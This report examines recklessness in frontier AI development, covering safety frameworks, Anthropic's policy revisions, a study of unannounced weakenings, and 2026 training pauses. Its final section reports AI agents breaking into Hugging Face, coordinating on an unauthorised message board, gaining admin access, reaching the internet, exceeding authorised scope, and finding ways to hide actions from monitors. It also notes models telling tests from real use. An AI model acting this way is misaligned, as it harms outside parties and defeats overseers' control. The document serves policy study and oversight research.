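# Preventing recklessness in frontier AI development: safety cases, audits, licensing and the evidence that they work

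## What recklessness means here, and what could restrain it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models can write software and answer scientific questions, but they may also help people attack computer systems or build biological weapons, and some researchers fear that humans could lose control of later models. Nobody can yet say with confidence how likely such harm is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting early may entrench rules that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Developers face a similar dilemma with every new model, and they decide under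 commercial pressure. Policies, audits and laws that might keep them from going ahead too soon have multiplied since 2023, but evidence that these measures change what developers do is much scarcer.

### Recklessness, negligence and accepted risk

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes drafted by the American Law Institute, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and so departs grossly from what a law-abiding person would do in his situation. He acts negligently when he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. English criminal law makes a similar distinction. Since R v G (2003), which the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* summarises, a defendant is reckless about a result only if he was himself aware of the risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances he knew of.

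Neither test makes every dangerous act reckless. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* includes an example from the reporter of the Code, in which a surgeon performs an operation that he knows will very likely kill the patient, but reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless, because he has weighed the risk and has a good reason to take it. Organisations can be reckless, however. In Fenimore v. Regents (2016), a case in Justia's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained*, a California court held that a jury may see a care facility's knowing breach of staffing rules to cut costs as "qualitatively different than simple negligence".

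Applied to AI, recklessness means that a developer goes ahead despite knowing of a serious risk it has not adequately examined or reduced. The word describes conduct here, without implying that a court would convict. American courts have in any case interpreted the civil-law definition inconsistently for two centuries, according to *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, an article in the *Washington University Law Review*.

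Suppose a new model can give real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. A developer that never thought to test for this, and should have, is negligent. A developer is reckless if its testers report a worrying result and it releases the model on the planned date, before they can follow it up. If the developer instead finishes the study, adds safeguards, estimates the remaining danger and judges on good grounds that the benefits outweigh it, it has accepted a risk without being reckless, although the decision may still turn out badly and the people exposed may object to it.

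Testing makes a company aware of risks, so a company that avoids looking for them is negligent rather than reckless. A restraint that punished only recklessness would therefore give companies a reason not to look. Any workable restraint has to include a duty to look for risks.

The word "adequately" is harder to apply. Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and that companies often set their risk tolerance implicitly, through their policies and habits. Explicit numerical limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power are rare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of stable scientific consensus, and adds that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. In practice,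 then, the company whose conduct is in question usually decides whether it has studied the risk enough.

### What a developer decides, and with what restraints

Training begins with pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Pretraining produces a file of numerical weights that a thief could copy. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, so any assessment at this point is partly a forecast. Internal deployment usually follows, with staff using the model to write software, for instance, or to help build its successor. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. The decision that outsiders see is whether and how to release the model. A company can offer it to a small group, sell access through an online service that the company can later restrict, or publish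 the weights, after which others can copy and alter the model beyond the company's control.

A rule that applies only at release does not restrain a developer's earlier decisions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on "whether its developers are willing (or required) to hold it back". Existing instruments differ in whether they rely on developers' willingness or on requirements.

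The *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to them, depends mostly on the developer's willingness. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Its central element is the *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the developer commits to tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. The developer checks whether a model has reached a threshold by running *evaluations*, tests of what the model can do or tends to do. These tests have become harder to trust because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may escape notice.

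A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer must make that argument, and a list of tests that found nothing wrong is not enough unless the developer also explains why those tests would have found the danger. In an *audit*, an independent party examines whether a developer meets a stated standard. An auditor can report a failing, but whether the developer then has to stop depends on the contract or law that governs the audit.

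Under *licensing*, an activity may not begin or continue without an authority's permission. Amodei proposed something close to this for AI in June 2026, modelled on the American aviation regulator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test AI models before release, and a government agency could block or withdraw those that posed unacceptable risk. Under *liability*, a developer needs no permission but must pay for harm its model causes, which should make it careful beforehand. Whether an AI developer would have to pay is uncertain, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because developers, application builders and users share the responsibility.

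### Why a well-meaning developer may still go too fast

Much of the harm a frontier model could do would fall on people who neither built nor bought it. Economists call this an external cost. The company collects the revenue from an early release but bears only part of the damage. Competition adds to the pressure to release early. Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of weeks can therefore use up much of a lead. In its October 2026 stock-market filing, Anthropic told prospective investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

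Other dangerous industries became safer partly by learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that this will be enough for AI, including that some harms could be irreversible or global and that capabilities may outrun safeguards. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when the danger is rare and large. A company that took an independent 1% risk of catastrophe with each release would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten releases without one, and its managers might well conclude that the warnings had been wrong.

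*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the AI race as a simple mathematical game. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for enmity; a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

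The main result is that more teams, more enmity between them and more knowledge of one another's capabilities generally raise the chance of disaster, although every team would rather avoid one. There are two exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the danger if skill counts for much more than risk-taking. And at low *µ* and low enmity, making everyone's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

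The simplest version, in which no team knows even its own capability, shows why. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* reaches *en*. When *µ* and *e* both equal 1, the chance of disaster is one half with two teams and four fifths with five. With two teams that can see each other's capabilities, it is two thirds.

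These results come from a game with one prize, one round and no regulator, in which Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be decisive. They did not observe any company. Still, teams in the game skimp on safety even though they would suffer the full harm of a disaster, so the race does damage there even when none of the harm falls on outsiders.

### A worked example

The following invented example includes the external cost again. A developer can release a model now or spend three months studying and repairing a suspected fault. Releasing now earns $1 billion more than waiting, but it carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, of which the developer could pay at most $50 billion.

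The expected harm is 1% of 500 billion dollars, or 5 billion, which is five times the gain. The developer's expected share of that harm is 1% of 50 billion, or 0.5 billion, so early release leaves the company 0.5 billion ahead. This can happen without anyone in the company being malicious or mistaken about the odds. On these figures, when the chance of disaster is between 0.2% and 2%, the developer profits from early release even though the expected harm to everyone exceeds the gain.

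An expected penalty above 0.5 billion dollars would reverse the company's choice. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, so a regulator that catches half of all violations needs a fine above 1 billion dollars, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine above 5 billion. The fines that American states have begun to set by statute should be compared with these figures. The fine must also apply to releasing without adequate study, whether or not harm follows, because after a 500-billion-dollar disaster the company would have no money left to pay it.

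A rule that makes rivals wait too reduces the developer's cost of waiting. Suppose 0.8 billion of the gain is business that competitors would take during the three months. If they also have to wait, waiting costs the developer only 0.2 billion in postponed sales.

| Situation (billions of dollars) | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of early release | Choice that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1.0 | 0.5 | Release |
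| Fine of 2, with a 40% chance of detection | 1.0 | 1.3 | Wait |
| Rivals must wait too | 0.2 | 0.5 | Wait |
| Developer able to pay for all the harm | 1.0 | 5.0 | Wait |

The common waiting rule would still need enforcement, since a company that released early while its rivals waited might win their customers. The calculation also leaves out what users gain from having the model sooner, and it treats the 1% as known. A developer that put the chance at 0.1% would calculate an expected harm of 0.5 billion dollars and conclude that early release was right for everybody. Incentives are therefore not enough, and somebody other than the developer has to check the estimate.

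### What would count as changed behaviour

To show that a mechanism restrained a developer, an investigator needs evidence that it led the developer to make a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made, such as postponing a release, withdrawing a product from sale or moving engineers from capability work to security. There must be a record that a threshold, an auditor's finding or a regulator's order came before the act and led to it. A release delayed because the chips arrived late does not count. The hardest part is establishing whether the developer would have done the same thing anyway. An investigator can look at what the company had planned beforehand, or at what similar companies not subject to the rule did.

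In 2025, several developers announced that their new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed capability thresholds, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The companies say their safety frameworks prompted them to do this. Outsiders do not know what the companies gave up by doing so, or whether fear of lawsuits and bad publicity would have led to the same safeguards without a framework.

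Published documents alone cannot fill that gap. A safety framework records what a developer intends to do, and a model card, which describes a model and its test results, contains what the developer chose to include. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) built a critique of such disclosures on that remark in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Few outsiders have checked whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because no standardised external audit exists. Bengio and colleagues cite one study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

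Outsiders may be unable to verify even a genuine delay. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off a training run by at least six weeks, Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Tech Trenches still believed there had been some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. A dated plan, given to an independent party before the decision, would have been stronger evidence than either the announcement or the filing.

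## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: how far voluntary commitments bind

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other large developer had a safety framework. It had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. The company wrote the policy voluntarily, and its own board approves the changes. Because the versions are public, outsiders can compare what Anthropic promised in each one with what it did when a promise became hard to keep.

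### How thresholds triggered safeguards

Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), each time a model reached a capability threshold. ASL-3, the stricter of the two levels it first defined in detail, had a deployment standard against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

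Anthropic expected its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and so build them sooner. It also expected other developers to copy the policy. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic expected to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act as well.

The ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's behavior. To meet the deployment standard, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous chemical and biological content. It activated the safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic itself says that the policy pushed it to develop them. It also says that they came at a reasonable cost, so the episode does not show whether the policy could have forced a large sacrifice.

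Anthropic also changed the policy's requirements over time. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. In version 2.0, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied ASL-3, and removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the security standard had to stop. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Each change may have been sensible, but Anthropic was deciding how demanding its own standard should be.

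A conditional commitment works only if somebody can tell when its condition has been met, and by 2026 Anthropic often could not. This caused more trouble than timetables did. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had similar difficulty with the threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, while conceding that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

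### The promise to pause

Version 1.0 contained the plainest commitment, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their safety level. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, compares this with version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024. Under that version, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve simpler or faster measures if these gave the same assurance.

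It is debatable whether the pause survived this revision. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu considers the new wording a weakening that Anthropic did not identify in its account. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, instead treats the main elements of the first version as continuing through version 2.2. Version 2.2 gives that reading some support, because it required Anthropic to pause pretraining if a new model was as capable as one that needed the ASL-3 security standard and that standard was not yet in place. A promise to pause therefore existed until 2026, although it was narrower than the original and left more to management's judgement.

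### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do at each of four capability thresholds from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could dramatically accelerate research, for instance, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not exploit the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work and test its safeguards more aggressively. It says it will try to advance the industry recommendations but cannot commit to following them alone.

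The policy now relies heavily on two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, and Anthropic grades itself against them but does not treat them as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must explain how dangerous the company's models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

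Version 3.0 also requires an outside review of the Risk Report when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has cut important information from the published report. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The reviewer can publish disagreements but cannot stop a release.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

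| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
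| A competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither delay is likely to happen often. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a significant lead is likely to be rare. The second promise lapses if a single competitor with a comparable model is careless. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen.

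### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public comes from all developers together, and that a pause by one of them could leave the world less safe. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that the ambiguity of its test results had weakened the public case for action, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that the highest safeguards may be beyond any single company. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5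 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

The argument is coherent and resembles the racing game described earlier, in which a team that is careful alone risks losing. Its weak point is timing, because Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise in anticipation of a conflict between keeping it and being safe, so nobody learned whether it would have kept the promise under pressure.

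In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits Anthropic with announcing that it was dropping earlier commitments before it broke them in practice. But he argues that people had relied on those commitments, and that abandoning them makes future agreements harder, both between laboratories and with governments. In a second post with the same title, he calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and readers must therefore trust the company's intentions. He also cites the commentator Peter Wildeford's view that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company does not, at least while it is ahead, follow the rules it recommends to everyone.

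Anthropic replies that it always described the RSP as a living document. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, maintains that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It put off a training run in November 2026, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company described this step as proactive. But any company is free to pause without a policy, so the statement does little to answer the critics, who objected to losing an obligation that others could plan around.

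The goals have had some success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers, almost three months before the target date. The goal was to match or beat the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses, and Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence of reaching it. The company made the comparison itself. Version 3.2 also strengthened oversight by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

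The threshold for AI research provided a harder test in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The dates do not show that the review led to the determination. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold brings more documentation and possibly an outside review, but it does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything, and the company has a duty to delay only in the situations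 that depend on competitors.

### Twelve frameworks against a common standard

Other developers followed Anthropic's example. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. After the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting that same month, the number of developers with a framework rose to twelve. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

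Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was not due to a lack of known methods. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and most scored near zero on identifying kinds of danger not listed in advance.

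The scores measure developers' documents rather than their conduct, and Stelling and colleagues say that their scoring involved subjective judgement and rewarded the presence of a commitment rather than its quality. They derived the criteria from a standard that three of the six authors had helped to write. Their observations about wording depend less on the scores. Most developers wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", which makes these promises almost impossible to break.

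Several developers also measure their risk against their competitors'. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, and Google DeepMind's of September 2025 allows it to consider risk relative to competitors when deciding on releases. Anthropic's policy had always allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, and version 3.0 went further by making its promises to delay depend on competitors. If all three wait for evidence that the others are being careful, none has to take precautions first.

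### How much change goes unannounced

Revisions to a framework now have legal consequences. California's SB 53 can penalise a large developer for violating its own framework, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to maintain one. A developer may therefore avoid a violation by first weakening a promise it would otherwise break. Stelling and colleagues noticed that some commitments had weakened over time but did not measure how many of these changes the companies disclosed.

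Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to do so in September 2026. The collection covers 43 files of framework text from the twelve developers, nine companion documents and any explanations the developers published for their revisions. Zhu could not retrieve three of the companion documents, all earlier versions of Anthropic's compliance framework, because they were no longer on the site that had hosted them. Some of the 43 files replaced earlier texts without a change of version label. In March 2025, for example, Meta replaced its version 1.1 with a text, also labelled 1.1, that no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

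Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu selected twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 instances of commitments across them, recording whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added each one. A change counts as *material* if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who must act, or what the developer must disclose. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

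The next step was to read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A material change is *announced* if a reader of that account alone would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. It is *silent* if the account does not identify it even in this general way. Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent. Then

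strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

The four xAI pairs have no rate because the company published no account of its changes. The other eight came out as follows.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
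| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

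Anthropic's change from version 2.2 to 3.0 was the largest of these revisions. The strict count is 58 of 86 material changes (67%), and the lenient count is 27 (31%). Of the 86, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic's blog post explained the loss of the pause at length, and Zhu counts that change as announced. The changes Anthropic didn't announce were smaller, such as dropping a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards and moving its security-audit commitments to a separate compliance document.

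Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the policy with every textual change marked, for five other revisions. Zhu checked the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. With only the changelog and version history, two of the five would have counted as silent on the strict reading. Longer explanations, such as Anthropic's account of version 3.0 at more than 14,000 words, did not clearly lower the silent rate. Developers that listed more separate changes tended to have lower silent rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish the pattern.

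Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The frameworks also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to about 48%.

Developers also announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, but the gap almost disappears on the lenient reading (33% and 30%). Developers mentioned the general subject of both kinds of change about equally often, but they were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger.

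These results do not show that anyone meant to conceal anything. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may just describe the new measures they are proud of. The results also include no comparison with other industries, so 64% may be normal for documents of this kind.

The coding is a more serious limitation. Zhu, who devised the rules and held the hypothesis, was the only human coder. The independent checks came from versions of Claude, a model made by one of the companies under study. Two of these models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with Zhu about what had been announced was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a commitment had been announced or partially announced. The strict rate is more dependable than the lenient one,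 because it fell only from 67% to 64% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework. The strict rate of silence was 60% in the three revisions completed before that date and 67% in the five completed after it. This does not establish that the law failed or made matters worse, because the two groups contain mostly different companies and there is no comparison group of similar developers outside the law's reach. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

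Under the law, a developer can justify a revision to its framework in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, in a form that readers can check against the text. Without such a list, an auditor who works only from the current framework will assume that any standard the developer weakened without announcement had always been that weak.

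## The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work on their most capable models several times in 2026. Neither has reported that a regulator ordered it to do so. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, so these episodes are evidence about why a developer holds back when nobody can force it to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI staff were trying out a model built to work alone for long periods when it acted outside its instructions in ways the company's existing tests had not predicted. This was a smaller warning than the one that came later. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. The company restored limited access some weeks before it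 published this account on 20 July.

By then, in a much more serious incident, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, over several days in July. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills at the time and says they were trying to complete those tests. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was the main driver of the intrusion. The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. In late September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still described the incident in writing as the most severe the company had seen.

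Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated part of the incident, working inside OpenAI for a total of six days. In their report, published on 26 August (Redwood Research, 2026; METR, 2026), they found that the agents had used a shared message board, which nobody had authorised, to coordinate the attack. Agence France-Presse, in its coverage of the report, put the number of agents involved at nearly 700. The investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

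However, they concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded both earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The earlier incidents matter because recklessness depends on what a developer knew beforehand. Axios reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach. Managers would have been reckless if they understood those signs and carried on without examining them, but the public evidence does not establish who saw the signs or how they interpreted them.

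In a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, reported on 22 October, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

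### What each company stopped

Much of the work the companies halted was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Models often practise with software tools at this stage, so an unfinished model may have access to real computers and networks. The table lists the main stoppages from July onwards. Astra is the model OpenAI began releasing in September as GPT-6 Astra.

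| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra might be critically dangerous | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Some other research, under tighter controls | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August |
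| Anthropic, August | Probably break-ins by its own models during tests | Riskier RL environments; outside cyber evaluations | Lower-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | Security testing | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra strayed beyond its authorised scope in tests | The model's planned October release | Access to GPT-6 Astra | No new date reported at the time |
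| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model; general release of some newer models | Small-scale research; sales of existing models | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI's first response was the most abrupt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training relied on, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. The company also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. OpenAI publicly disclosed the two-week RL pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run ten days later,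 according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

The second reason OpenAI gave in August came from its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was supposed to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate for such a model.

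On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached this level. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work involving the model. Some Astra training met the new requirements and continued, but a significant number of other tasks were delayed. The framework may therefore have required part of the August stoppage. But OpenAI did not cite the halt clause in its account, and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, and it began a limited release two days later.

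The August changes also set out when OpenAI's staff should pause work. An automated system monitors training and evaluation runs that involve tools, and OpenAI aims for it to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The system relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals, a problem that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, acknowledged. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the method might become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

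In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Accounts differ on when the resulting pause began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, dates the decision to Friday 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes an October statement in which OpenAI said it had resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That puts the start at about 20 September. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI stopped the affected run at once and the rest of the work later in the week. Press Trust of India's September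 report supports this reading.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found several ways out, some of which reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. It reported finding no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

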